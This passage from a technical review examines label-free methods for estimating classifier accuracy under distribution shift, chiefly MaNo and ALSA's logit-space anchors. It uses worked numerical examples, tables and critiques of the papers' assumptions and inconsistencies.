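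They also prove an inequality to link the criterion with mistakes. It states that the average error (one minus the probability of the correct class), the average KL divergence between equal probabilities and the softmax output, and the average entropy add up to at most the criterion plus log(*e* + 1/*k*). But the criterion is equal to that KL divergence plus log *k*, so the divergence cancels from both sides. What remains is

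average error + average entropy ≤ log *k* + log(*e* + 1/*k*)

The inequality holds for any classifier on any data, because the error is at most 1 and the entropy is at most log *k*. It therefore doesn't show that a high criterion value means few mistakes.

### The choice of 5

Xie and colleagues tested several thresholds with ResNet18. The table gives the R-squared of the best-fitting line between MaNo's score and accuracy.

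| Threshold | CIFAR-10 | Office-Home | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always softmax), 1 or 3 | 0.995 | 0.926 | 0.541 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.926 | 0.827 |
| 7 or 9 | 0.995 | 0.777 | 0.827 |

The switch to the polynomial makes a large difference on PACS, but a threshold of 7 would also apply it to Office-Home and reduce R-squared there from 0.926 to 0.777. Of the six values tested, only 5 selects the better normalisation for both data sets. Xie and colleagues say their experiments partly motivated the choice, and both data sets are among the benchmarks they use to compare MaNo with other estimators. The comparison may therefore make MaNo look somewhat better than it is.

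Xie and colleagues' theoretical argument for setting MaNo's threshold to 5 uses Chebyshev's inequality, which states that a random quantity lies more than *η* standard deviations from its mean with a probability of at most 1/*η*². With *η* = 5, this is 4%, and they want to use softmax only when the criterion is that extreme. But the 5 in the inequality is a number of standard deviations, while MaNo compares the criterion itself with 5. If the criterion had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, five standard deviations above the mean would be 5. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it would be 6.5. MaNo also doesn't limit softmax to rare cases, since Xie and colleagues report that the criterion was above 5 on eight of their twelve benchmarks.

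The number of classes also affects the criterion. Xie and colleagues drew logits at random between −5 and 5 for 100,000 simulated models with 2 to 100 classes. Above about 25 classes, the criterion was higher than 5 for 99% of the models, so MaNo would almost always have used softmax. They caution that this result doesn't apply directly to real networks, because in their experiments MaNo used both normalisations above and below 25 classes.

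Still, the criterion can never be lower than log *k*, its value when all the probabilities are equal. This minimum is 1.95 for the seven classes of PACS and 4.17 for the 65 of Office-Home. With 149 or more classes, it exceeds 5, so MaNo can never use the polynomial, however uncertain the classifier is.

This conflicts with the paper's statement that the criterion was at most 5 on all four natural-shift benchmarks (PACS, Office-Home, DomainNet and RxRx1-WILDS, a set of microscope images of cells). DomainNet has 345 classes and RxRx1-WILDS more than 1,000. One possible explanation is that the code uses a different criterion. The conference poster and slides by Xie and colleagues give the criterion as the KL divergence alone, without the added log *k*, so its minimum is zero for any number of classes. The two versions can select different normalisations for the same data.

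The results for Office-Home are also inconsistent. In the test of thresholds, a threshold of 5 gives the same R-squared as always using softmax, which suggests MaNo used softmax there. Xie and colleagues separately added the same switch to other estimators and compared the R-squared with and without it.

| Estimator | PACS, softmax | PACS, with switch | Office-Home, softmax | Office-Home, with switch |
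|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.594 | 0.574 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.609 | 0.851 | 0.692 | 0.826 |
| MaNo | 0.541 | 0.827 | 0.929 | 0.926 |

If the switch had selected softmax on Office-Home, the figures for that data set would not have changed. On PACS with softmax, MaNo did worse than both of the other estimators, and with the switch it still did slightly worse than the nuclear norm. The improvement on PACS therefore comes from the polynomial and not from the L4 norm, although the polynomial did not help average confidence.

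### Where MaNo relies on softmax

On the eight benchmarks with synthetic corruptions or subpopulation shifts, MaNo uses softmax and so ignores the common level of the logits, yet its average R-squared ranged from 0.972 to 0.996. On TinyImageNet, for instance, it averaged 0.980 against 0.727 for average confidence, although both used only softmax probabilities and differed in how they summarised them. This is strong evidence against the claim that softmax loses too much information to estimate accuracy, at least under these kinds of shift.

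The PACS results are the best evidence that softmax can be harmful, but they don't show why. MaNo's polynomial might help because it limits the effect of large errors, uses the common level, or gives weight to very negative logits. Running MaNo on centred logits would test the role of the common level. Running it with a high-temperature softmax would test whether slowing the exponential's growth is enough. Xie and colleagues report neither experiment. COT, which uses only softmax probabilities, reached an R-squared of 0.790 on PACS with the same network, not far below MaNo's 0.827.

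### Later use

Later work has adopted MaNo as a tool, but Liu and colleagues don't compare ALSA with it in their main experiments. Their baselines there include average confidence, DoC, ATC and COT, so the results don't show which of the two approaches to logits works better.

skada, a software library for adapting models to new data, includes MaNo as a way to score models without target labels. It keeps the fourth power and the threshold of 5 as defaults, and users can set the threshold to zero to always apply softmax. Gnassounou, Flamary and colleagues wrote the scoring code (*Source code for skada.metrics*), and one of them, Ambroise Odonnat, also worked on MaNo. For models that are not neural networks, skada applies the norm to the predicted probabilities instead of the logits.

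## Learned anchors in logit space

ALSA, the estimator by Liu and colleagues, uses the validation set to learn where in logit space a classifier tends to be right or wrong, whereas MaNo applies one fixed formula to every classifier's logits. ALSA estimates accuracy directly, so unlike MaNo it needs no regression on labelled target sets.

ALSA can also use the common level of the logits, which softmax removes. However, it compares logit vectors only by direction, so doubling all of an input's logits changes the softmax confidence but not ALSA's estimate.

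### Position, peak and decay

Logit space has one axis per class, and an input is a point whose coordinates are its logits. An anchor is a point in the same space with two further numbers attached. Its peak *p* is the strongest influence it can have. A positive peak means that predictions near the anchor tend to be right, and a negative one that they tend to be wrong. Its decay *v* sets how quickly the influence fades with distance. (Liu and colleagues call *v* a variance, but a larger *v* makes the influence narrower, the opposite of what a variance normally does.)

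In the main version of ALSA, the influence of an anchor on an input follows a bell-shaped, or Gaussian, curve:

influence = *p* exp(−*v*² *d*²)

Here *d* is the cosine distance between the input's logits *z* and the anchor's position *a*:

*d* = 1 − (*z* · *a*) / (‖*z*‖ ‖*a*‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The distance is 0 if they point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues chose this distance because its limited range keeps the anchors' parameters from reaching extreme values during training.

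They also test an exponential version, which leaves the distance unsquared:

influence = *p* exp(−*v*² *d*)

With a decay of 1, the two versions fade as follows.

| Cosine distance | Gaussian (% of peak) | Exponential (% of peak) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 78 | 61 |
| 1 | 37 | 37 |
| 2 | 2 | 14 |

The Gaussian curve is nearly flat close to the anchor, while the exponential one drops at once but has a longer tail.

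ALSA adds up the influences of all the anchors on an input and passes the total through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−total)), to estimate the probability that the classifier is right about that input. A total of 0 gives 50%, a total of 6 gives 99.75% and a total of −6 gives 0.25%. The estimated accuracy is the average of these probabilities over all target inputs, apart from a correction for inputs far from every anchor.

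### An example with two anchors

Suppose a two-class classifier has only two anchors. The first is at (1, −1), with a peak of 6 and a decay of 1. The second is at (1, 0.5), with a peak of −6 and a decay of 5.

For an input with logits (4, 1), the dot product with the first anchor is 4 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 3. The lengths of the two vectors are 4.12 and 1.41, so the cosine is 3/5.83 = 0.514 and the distance is 0.486. The first anchor's influence is 6 × exp(−0.486²) = 4.74. The second anchor is closer, at a distance of 0.024, and has an influence of −5.92. The total is −1.18, which the sigmoid turns into 0.24.

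| Logits | Influence of first anchor | Influence of second anchor | Total | ALSA's estimate | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 4.74 | −5.92 | −1.18 | 0.24 | 0.953 |
| (10, 7) | 3.03 | −5.98 | −2.95 | 0.05 | 0.953 |
| (8, 2) | 4.74 | −5.92 | −1.18 | 0.24 | 0.998 |

If these three inputs were the whole target set, ALSA would estimate 17% accuracy and average confidence would estimate 97%. The gap is this wide only because the example uses invented anchors to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

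With the same anchors, the exponential version gives 0.59 for (4, 1) and 0.12 for (10, 7). Anchors fitted for one version therefore don't work in the other.

### Fitting the anchors

Liu and colleagues pick validation inputs at random and place one anchor on the logits of each. An anchor's peak starts at a fixed positive value if the classifier was right about that input, and at a fixed negative value if it was wrong. They draw the starting decays from a normal distribution. When they also drew the starting positions from a normal distribution instead of the validation set, the estimates were nearly identical across the region where the logits lie.

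Training then adjusts positions, peaks and decays together to minimise the binary cross-entropy:

loss = −Σᵢ [ *δ*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ + (1 − *δ*ᵢ) log(1 − *q*ᵢ) ]

Here *q*ᵢ is ALSA's estimate for validation input *i*, and *δ*ᵢ is 1 if the classifier was right about it and 0 if it was wrong. ALSA uses the labels only to compute *δ*ᵢ, so when the classifier is wrong, it makes no difference which other class was correct.

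Suppose the input with logits of (4, 1) belongs to the validation set and the classifier was right about it. Its loss is −log 0.24, or about 1.44, compared with 0.27 if the classifier had been wrong. A gradient step of size 1 that changes only the peaks raises the first peak from 6 to 6.60 and the second from −6 to −5.25. This raises the estimate for this input from 0.24 to 0.51, and it also raises the estimates for other inputs whose logits point in similar directions.

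After each pass through the validation set, Liu and colleagues compare the average estimate with the classifier's true accuracy on that set, and they stop training once the two differ by less than 0.00001. ALSA's average estimate therefore matches true accuracy on source data by construction, much as ATC's does.

The stopping rule requires only that the average estimate match validation accuracy. If validation accuracy is 80%, anchors that estimate 80% for every input satisfy the rule, but they would also estimate 80% for any target set. Minimising the loss pushes the anchors to separate correct predictions from incorrect ones, but how far they separate them depends on how soon the average estimate matches validation accuracy and training stops.

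### Inputs far from every anchor

The anchors have almost no influence on an input that lies far from all of them, so the sigmoid gives it about 50%. With ten classes, that is a high estimate for an input unlike anything in the validation set. Liu and colleagues assume that the classifier guesses at random on such inputs, so they use one divided by the number of classes instead, which is 10% here.

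The paper gives two different rules for when the fallback applies. In the main text's formula, it applies when the *total* influence on an input, ignoring its sign, is below a threshold. In Appendix E, it applies when *no single anchor's* influence is above the threshold. The later discussion of the threshold also refers to single anchors.

The two rules disagree when strong anchors cancel out. If one anchor contributes 4 to an input and another contributes −4, the total is zero, which corresponds to 50%. That may be a well-informed estimate, since the classifier was right about some nearby validation inputs and wrong about others. The appendix rule keeps it, but the main-text rule replaces it with 10% if there are ten classes.

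The threshold depends on a setting *α* between 0 and 1:

*t* = 6 exp(−(erf⁻¹(*α*))²)

The function erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which measures areas under a bell curve. An anchor's influence drops to *t* at the distance that encloses a share *α* of the area under its influence curve. For the exponential version, the threshold is 6(1 − *α*). The 6 stands for the peak of a fully confident anchor, because a total of 6 already means a 99.75% chance of being right. Liu and colleagues use 6 in every test.

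The main-text rule discards every total close to zero, which has the odd effect of also discarding every estimate close to 50%, regardless of why the estimate is there.

| *α* | Threshold | Estimates that the main-text rule replaces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.64 | 7% to 93% |
| 0.9 | 1.55 | 17% to 83% |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 29% to 71% |
| 0.99 | 0.22 | 45% to 55% |

With *α* at 0.8 and ten classes, an input's estimated 90% chance of being right would become 10%. In the two-anchor example, the estimate for (4, 1) would rise from 0.24 to 0.5. The appendix rule would leave it at 0.24 because both anchors have an influence well above 2.64.

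The main-text rule can also make the estimated accuracy differ from validation accuracy, because the stopping rule uses the estimates before any fallback. If a tenth of the validation inputs have estimates of 50%, replacing those estimates with 10% lowers the estimated accuracy by four percentage points on the data used to fit the anchors.

The appendix rule looks like the intended one, since it picks out only unfamiliar inputs, while the other rule also picks out uncertain ones. Liu and colleagues have released their code, so anyone reproducing the results can check which rule it applies.

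Even the appendix rule may seldom apply. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, so when *α* is 0.95, an anchor with a peak of 6 and a decay below 0.69 has an influence above the threshold in every direction. One such anchor is enough to disable the fallback. With two classes, the fallback makes little difference anyway, because its value of 1/2 is also the sigmoid's output at zero influence.

### What direction leaves out

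In the two-anchor example, ALSA gives different estimates for (4, 1) and (10, 7), which have the same softmax confidence. However, it gives the same estimate for (4, 1) and (8, 2), whose softmax confidences are 0.953 and 0.998.

Multiplying every logit by a positive constant leaves ALSA's cosine distances unchanged. ALSA therefore discards the overall scale of the logits, which softmax keeps, although it retains one kind of information that softmax loses. Liu and colleagues object to softmax because it loses differences in magnitude, yet the magnitude of the logit vector itself has no effect on their estimator.

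The anchors' lengths have no effect either, so (1, −1) and (10, −10) are the same anchor. With cosine distance, an anchor covers a cone that starts at the origin and extends indefinitely, not a small area within the band where the logits lie, as Liu and colleagues describe it on their poster. They do warn, in the caption to their plots of learned anchors, that influence fades with cosine distance and not with the ordinary distance visible in the plots.

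Because ALSA ignores the length of the logit vector, overconfidence that comes only from all the logits being too large does not affect it. ALSA also needs no temperature scaling, since dividing the logits by a temperature changes only their length. Liu and colleagues apply temperature scaling to every other method in their comparison.

Ignoring the length of the logit vector is a problem when a shift in the data shrinks the logits. Suppose that worsening blur turns logits of (8, 2) into (4, 1) and then into (0.4, 0.1). Confidence falls from 0.998 to 0.953 and then to 0.574, which is at least a hint that something is wrong, but ALSA's estimate stays at 0.24. Real corruptions probably change the direction as well, so the effect should be weaker in practice. Still, shrinking logits would explain why Peng and colleagues saw average energy rise as fog thickened. Liu and colleagues report that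 ALSA tends to overestimate accuracy under extreme corruption. They attribute this to the classifier's behaviour becoming heavily distorted, but ignoring length could also contribute.

Other research on logits suggests that discarding the length of the logit vector can sometimes help. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) is about selective classification, in which a classifier declines to answer when its confidence is low. Its score is the largest logit after dividing an input's logits by their *p*-norm, a measure of length that equals Euclidean length when *p* = 2. With *p* = 2, the score is the cosine of the angle between the logit vector and the predicted class's axis, which is almost what an ALSA anchor on that axis would measure. The score improved on the usual ones for some classifiers, and the method falls back to softmax confidence for the rest. Larger values of *p* worked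 significantly better than 2, so the cosine may not be the best choice even where normalising helps.

Selective classification depends only on how a score ranks inputs, so a score that does well at it may still estimate overall accuracy poorly.

### Two classes

Discarding the logit vector's length is most harmful with two classes. Under the assumptions of Liu and colleagues' band calculation, two-class logits lie near a line through the origin. If they lay exactly on it, every logit vector would point in one of two directions, (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and the direction would show only the predicted class.

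A fully fitted ALSA would then produce only two estimates, one per predicted class. Suppose a classifier was correct for 95% of the validation birds it called land birds and 80% of those it called water birds. If it calls half the target birds land birds and half water birds, ALSA estimates an accuracy of 87.5%. That may well be close to the true accuracy under some shifts, but within each predicted class, ALSA would give the same estimate to a prediction with a gap of 0.1 between its logits as to one with a gap of 10.

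The line may also miss the origin, because real features don't always average zero. The table compares the cosine distance from the direction (1, −1) in the two cases, assuming that all inputs have the same common level.

| Gap between logits | Confidence | Distance, common level 0 | Distance, common level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0 | 0.293 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0 | 0.019 |
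| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0 | 0.005 |

With a common level of 1, the direction does depend on the gap. It then contains the same information as the softmax probabilities and saturates in a similar way, since gaps of 10 and 20 give almost the same distance.

ALSA gains nothing in either case from the common level of the logits, which softmax removes. It can gain only if that level differs between inputs, and then the level and the gap between the logits are hard to separate, because the direction depends on their ratio. For example, logits of (4, 1) have a common level of 2.5 and a gap of 3. Logits of (8, 2) have twice the level and twice the gap, but the same direction.

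In a narrow band around the origin, small variations in the common level could still help ALSA a little. At a common level of 0.1, a confident prediction with logits of (2.1, −1.9) is at a distance of 0.001 from (1, −1), while a doubtful one with logits of (0.2, 0) is at a distance of 0.29. Only predictions with small gaps can point far from the line, so ALSA could learn to associate those directions with lower accuracy. But a prediction with logits of (0.1, −0.1) is just as doubtful and points exactly along the line, so ALSA would treat it like the confident ones.

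If the anchors were fitted to centred logits, every two-class vector would lie on a single line through the origin. All three inputs in the two-anchor example would then get an estimate of 0.998, and any remaining advantage of ALSA on real data would have to come from the predicted class alone.

Direction is more informative when there are more classes. For three classes, centred logits of (2, −1, −1) have one clear top class, while (1, 1, −2) have a tie for the top. The cosine distance between them is 0.5, so separate anchors can easily cover the two patterns. ALSA still cannot distinguish (2, 1, 0) from (20, 10, 0), although their softmax confidences are 0.665 and 0.99995.

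### Ablations

To see which parts of the method were useful, Liu and colleagues ran an ablation in which they held some of the anchors' parameters at their starting values and trained the others. They fixed the positions, the peaks, the decays, or both the peaks and decays, and compared each version with the full method. They tested GCN and SAGE networks on the citation data and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two newer collections of photographs for the CIFAR-10 classes.

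The full method had the lowest MAE every time, by varying margins. Liu and colleagues explain that fixed positions confine the anchors to particular regions, and fixed peaks or decays prevent a fine-grained fit.

These results show that it is worth training all three kinds of parameter. They provide little evidence about whether ALSA needs logits, since every variant takes logits as input and compares them by cosine distance. Replacing cosine distance with Euclidean distance would have shown whether the logit vector's length is worth keeping.

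### Choosing the number of anchors and the fallback threshold

With too few anchors, ALSA cannot capture the pattern of right and wrong predictions in the validation set. Liu and colleagues found that the error falls quickly as the number of anchors grows, then levels off. On Waterbirds, the learned anchors form a similar pattern whether there are 100 or 500, with positive and negative peaks clustered in separate regions.

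Liu and colleagues tested 100 to 700 anchors on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, but their table of training times lists 3,000 for CIFAR-10. They tested 1,000 to 6,000 on the citation network.

Each anchor has one number per class for its position, plus a peak and a decay, so the number of parameters grows quickly. The table lists the anchors, training times and resulting parameter counts. Amazon-WILDS is a language task of predicting a product review's star rating, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

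| Data set | Classes | Anchors | Parameters | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 500 | 2,000 | 20 seconds |
| Office-31 | 31 | 300 | 9,900 | 5 seconds |
| Amazon-WILDS | 5 | 5,000 | 35,000 | 4 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3,000 | 36,000 | 10 seconds |
| MNIST | 10 | 3,000 | 36,000 | 30 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 3,000 | 306,000 | 20 seconds |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20,040,000 | 30 minutes |

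ATC fits a single threshold, while ALSA has about 400 parameters for every image in ImageNet's official 50,000-image validation set. ALSA could therefore memorise the validation set by placing a narrow negative anchor around each mistake, and its average estimate would still match the validation accuracy. The stopping rule may end training before this happens, but isn't guaranteed to, because memorised answers also satisfy it. Fitting the anchors on half the validation set and checking the estimates on the other half would reveal the problem.

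The fallback threshold is harder to choose. If *α* is too small, ALSA assigns the fallback value to too many inputs and underestimates accuracy. If *α* is too large, ALSA leaves unfamiliar inputs at 50% and overestimates accuracy. Liu and colleagues find that ALSA works well over a broad middle range of values and that extreme values increase the error. The citation network appears to be much more sensitive than CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, since the error axis on its plot runs to 25 percentage points, compared with 8 for the other two. This may be because the network has 40 classes, so its fallback value is only 2.5%. Moving an input between 50% and the fallback value changes its estimate by 47.5 points, compared with 40 points when there are ten classes.

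ALSA users have no target labels for tuning *α*. The validation set is a poor substitute because the anchors start on validation inputs, so few of those inputs are far from every anchor. The best users can do is compute the estimate for several values of *α* and see how much it changes. If it changes a lot, many target inputs are near the threshold, and the estimate relies heavily on the assumption that the classifier is guessing.

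### Running cost

ALSA compares every input with every anchor, so the work grows with the number of inputs times the number of anchors. Once the anchors are fitted, the time is proportional to the size of the target set. For 10,000 images, 20,000 anchors and 1,000 classes, this takes about 200 billion multiplications, which the graphics cards Liu and colleagues used (an RTX 2080 Ti and an A100) can easily handle. Their timing plots for all the estimators extend to about 0.4 seconds on CIFAR-10.2 and 8 seconds on Amazon-WILDS.

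The anchors are fitted to one classifier. Retraining the classifier can give the same photograph quite different logits, so the anchors have to be fitted again. This takes half a minute or less for most of the data sets.

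## What must stay the same for any estimate to work

ALSA's estimate is reliable only if the classifier is equally accurate on source and target examples with the same logits. Every estimator needs an assumption of this kind, because there are no target labels to check it against.

### Success rates that carry over

Suppose an estimator groups inputs by some quantity *h*, which could be the confidence or the whole logit vector. The accuracy on the target data is

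target accuracy = Σ_h (share of target inputs with value *h*) × (success rate on target inputs with value *h*)

The estimator can measure the shares from unlabelled target inputs, but the success rates require labels, so it takes them from the validation set. Apart from sampling noise, the estimate is correct if the success rate at each value of *h* is the same on source and target data, and if the source data contain every value of *h* that occurs on the target. Garg and colleagues state similar conditions for the labels themselves. Estimating accuracy requires slightly weaker conditions, because a wrong "cat" prediction counts the same whether the photograph shows a dog or a horse.

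Reweighting applies this formula with confidence as *h*. ALSA approximates it with the direction of the logit vector as *h*, except for inputs far from every anchor, which get a fallback value. Average confidence instead works only if the classifier is calibrated overall on the target data, and DoC works only if the classifier is as overconfident there as on the source data. ATC is accurate only if its two kinds of mistake balance, which stable success rates don't guarantee. In the cat and dog example, reweighting estimated 67% and ATC 50%, so ATC's estimate was too low if the success rates in the two confidence intervals carried over.

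Xie and colleagues acknowledge that MaNo needs the errors in the logits to be limited in size and not to disturb the ranking of the classes too much. The line that converts MaNo's score into an accuracy must also hold on the new data. Garg and colleagues tested such a line for DoC on Living-17, a set of animal photographs. They fitted the line on shifted photographs of the kinds of animal in the classifier's training data, then applied it to kinds that were not in that data. The line cut DoC's MAE from 24.41 to 13.26 percentage points, but ATC's MAE was 10.22 without one.

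### A shift that ATC survives and one that it doesn't

Garg and colleagues also analyse a simple model in which ATC estimates accuracy exactly. Each input has two features. The sign of the first always matches the class, while the second is +1 or −1 and matches the class most of the time. The classifier adds the two features and predicts the class from the sign of the sum, and its confidence increases with the sum's absolute value.

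For example, suppose the size of the first feature is spread evenly between 0.2 and 2.2. When the second feature matches the class, the classifier is always right. When it doesn't, the classifier is wrong whenever the size of the first feature is less than 1, which is 40% of the time. If a tenth of the source inputs have a mismatch, source accuracy is 96%. ATC then sets its threshold at 0.4, because the size of the sum is below 0.4 for 4% of source inputs.

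If the mismatches rise to 90% on the target data, true accuracy falls to 64%, and ATC also estimates 64%. The shift changes how many inputs have small sums, but the classifier is still right half the time when the sum is smaller than 0.8 and always right when it is larger.

Now suppose the first feature is also weaker on the target data and reaches only 1.2. True accuracy is 28%, but ATC estimates 46% and reweighting with ideal intervals estimates 55%. Predictions whose sums have a size between 0.2 and 0.8 were correct half the time on the source data but are always wrong on this target. Garg and colleagues point out that ATC overestimates accuracy when the range shrinks like this.

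### When the logit assumption is weaker

Let *r*(*z*) be the success rate at logits *z*, and *ρ*(*c*) the success rate at confidence *c*. The two are related by

*ρ*(*c*) = average of *r*(*z*) over the inputs whose logits give confidence *c*

The success rate at a given confidence can therefore change because *r* changes or because the mix of logit vectors at that confidence changes. An estimator that uses the logits can correct for a change in the mix.

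The outputs A = (0.6, 0.4, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) from the discussion of softmax illustrate this. They are equally common on the source data, where the classifier is right 50% of the time when it outputs A and 70% of the time when it outputs B. The table shows three possible target sets in which every confidence is still 0.6.

| What changes on the target | Share of A (%) | Right on A, B (%) | True accuracy (%) | Estimate from confidence (%) | Estimate from logits (%) |
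|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix only | 90 | 50, 70 | 52 | 60 | 52 |
| Mix and success rates | 90 | 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 52 |
| Success rates only | 50 | 30, 50 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Only the logit assumption holds in the first row, and only the confidence assumption holds in the second, because the changes in the mix and in the success rates cancel out there. So neither assumption implies the other in general, and using logits can make an estimate worse.

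The logit assumption is weaker if we want the confidence method to work for any mix of logits. That requires inputs with the same confidence to have the same success rate, whatever their logits. If this is true on both source and target data, and *ρ* carries over, then

*r*_target(*z*) = *ρ*_target(*c*) = *ρ*_source(*c*) = *r*_source(*z*)

so the logit assumption holds too. The first row of the table shows that the reverse is false. The logit assumption thus covers more shifts than this strict version of the confidence assumption, although in the cases where the strict version holds, logits add nothing except noise.

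The full softmax output also distinguishes A from B. Raw logits therefore work under more shifts than the full softmax output does only if the success rate depends on the logits' common level, which softmax removes.

### The cost of using more of the logits

A weaker assumption is harder to use with limited data. If 1,000 validation examples are divided into ten intervals by confidence, each interval contains 100 examples on average. A success rate of 80% in one interval then has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Splitting each of ten logits into "high" and "low" creates 1,024 regions with about one validation example in each, which is too few to estimate a region's success rate reliably.

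ALSA avoids this problem by letting each anchor influence nearby inputs. But this adds the assumption that success rates change smoothly from one direction in logit space to the next. If a narrow region is full of errors and contains few validation examples, the fitted anchors may miss it.

Target inputs can also fall in regions of confidence or logit space that contain no source inputs. Confidence always lies between 1/*k* and 1 for *k* classes, so a large validation set usually covers most of the range. Logits are unbounded, and with many classes, most combinations of logit values never occur in the validation set. The estimated success rate for those combinations is a guess, whether it comes from a distant anchor or from ALSA's fallback.

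### Why no estimator works for every shift

Suppose a classifier has learned from English text which sound each printed capital letter stands for. It then receives scans of letters shaped like B, H and P. If the letters are Latin, they stand for the sounds b, h and p, and the classifier's accuracy is 100%. If they are Cyrillic, they stand for v, n and r, and its accuracy is 0%. The scans are identical in both cases, and so are the representations, logits and confidences, so an estimator must produce the same accuracy estimate for both.

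Garg and colleagues prove that one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target data only if the assumptions about the shift allow just one possible set of label probabilities for the target inputs. This holds even with perfect knowledge of the labelled source distribution and of the target inputs.

Known label probabilities determine the accuracy of any classifier, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose that two different sets of label probabilities both fit the assumptions. With two classes, a classifier can predict, on every input where the sets disagree, the label that is less likely under the first set than under the second. Its error is then higher under the first set, even though the observable data are the same under both.

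The proof relies on being free to choose the classifier. A particular classifier's accuracy may be known even when the labels aren't. For example, if it predicts "cat" for a photograph that could show a dog or a horse but not a cat, the prediction is wrong whichever label is correct.

So no single method can handle every kind of shift, even if we allow only two well-behaved kinds. Suppose the source data has 40% clear photographs of cats, 40% clear photographs of dogs and 20% blurred photographs, half of them of cats and half of dogs. The classifier gets the clear ones right and calls every blurred one a cat. The target data has 16% clear photographs of cats, 64% clear photographs of dogs and 20% blurred photographs.

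- If a blurred photograph is still equally likely to show a cat or a dog, accuracy is 90%. This is covariate shift, in which the label probabilities for each input stay the same.
- If cats and dogs are each blurred as often as before, four fifths of the blurred photographs now show dogs, and accuracy is 84%. This is label shift, in which only the class proportions change.

The classifier's outputs are the same in both cases, so the user has to know which kind of shift occurred. Garg and colleagues say that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier in their example, but a sign error in the proof makes this claim too strong. If the source classes are equally common, a decision boundary halfway between them gives the same error under both assumptions. Their general result doesn't depend on this claim.

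### The same limit for prediction sets

A related result concerns classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of one. For every class, the set should contain the true label at least, say, 90% of the time. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) ask whether labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs are enough to achieve this without making the sets needlessly large.

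Suppose two targets have the same inputs but different labels. In the first, cats occur only among photographs that the classifier scores as fairly cat-like, while in the second they also occur among photographs that it scores as very unlike cats. To cover the cats in the second target, a method must include "cat" in the prediction sets for some of the low-scoring photographs. Without target labels, it can't tell the two targets apart, so it also includes "cat" for those photographs in the first target, where the label is useless. This applies to every method without target labels, including randomised ones, however many unlabelled inputs it has.

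A prediction set that includes every label is sure to contain the correct one. An accuracy estimate has no useful equivalent, because in the letters example, a range sure to contain the true accuracy would run from 0% to 100%.

Han and colleagues allow that label-free methods may still work, because assumptions such as covariate shift or label shift can rule out one of the two targets. Without such an assumption, the solution is to label some target data. To have 95% confidence that each of ten classes reaches 90% coverage, their procedure needs at least 57 labelled examples per class before it can reliably exclude any labels.

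Measuring overall accuracy takes relatively few labels. If the true accuracy is 80%, labelling 400 randomly chosen target inputs gives an estimate with a standard error of 2 percentage points, without any assumption about the shift. If the shift changes how often the model is correct on inputs with the same logits, analysing the logits in more detail cannot replace these labels.

### Information lost before the logits

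The success rate at fixed logits sometimes changes because different inputs can produce the same logits. In the two-feature model, features of 0.5 and −1 sum to −0.5 and give a wrong prediction, while features of −1.5 and +1 have the same sum and give a right one. On the target data, the first feature never exceeded 1.2 in magnitude, so the second combination disappeared. An estimator could have detected this change from the two features, but not from the classifier's output alone.

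The last layer of a real network can also discard a lot of information. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, this layer turns a representation of 512 numbers into ten logits, so at least 502 independent directions of change in the representation have no effect on any logit. The encoder may already have discarded other differences between the inputs.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) tried to measure this earlier loss in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. They call it "feature overlap" when an unfamiliar input and a training input have the same final representation. No score computed from that representation can distinguish the two.

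Pearce and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on each of five image datasets, using the other four as unfamiliar data. They used AUROC to measure how well different scores ranked unfamiliar images as more uncertain than familiar ones. Softmax entropy averaged 88.4%, and a model of how densely the training data filled each part of the representation space averaged 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to softmax being confident in regions without training data and to familiar images that are ambiguous. They attribute the 7.4 points between the density model and a perfect score to feature overlap.

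The table misprints the loss from overlap for CIFAR-10 as 0.7 points. The density score was 89.3%, so the loss should be 10.7, which also matches the reported average. The caption wrongly names saturation as the main cause of failure, although its share in the table is zero for these networks.

The 7.4 points are probably an overestimate, because the calculation attributes everything the density model misses to overlap, including misses caused by the model's own errors. Feature overlap almost vanished in networks pretrained on ImageNet, where the average density score was 100.0%. But those networks also had a different design and were tested on different datasets, such as flowers, pets and satellite images, so pretraining may not be the only reason.

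The experiment also measures how well unrelated images are detected, such as clothing shown to a digit classifier, and accuracy has no meaning for these images. It supports the idea that encoders discard useful information, but it doesn't show how much this harms accuracy estimates.

### Adding the distance to training data

In *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) recover some of the information that the last layer discards. For each target input, they compute the average distance from its representation to its 25 nearest neighbours in the training data. If the distance exceeds that of 99% of validation inputs, they count the prediction as wrong. Otherwise they apply ATC as usual.

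If ATC counts 70 of 100 target predictions as correct and 15 of those 70 are too far from the training data, the distance check lowers the estimate from 70% to 55%. The check never raises an estimate. It assumes that success rates carry over near the training data, rather than everywhere, and that all predictions further away are wrong.

The table gives the MAE in percentage points for some of the tests. SVHN contains photos of house numbers, Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals, and iWildCam contains animal photos from automatic cameras. The third column uses a separate distance limit for each class.

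| Training data → target data | ATC | ATC with distance | Limit per class | COT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10C | 1.20 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1.53 |
| ImageNet → ImageNetV2 | 1.90 | 1.43 | 0.64 | 5.70 |
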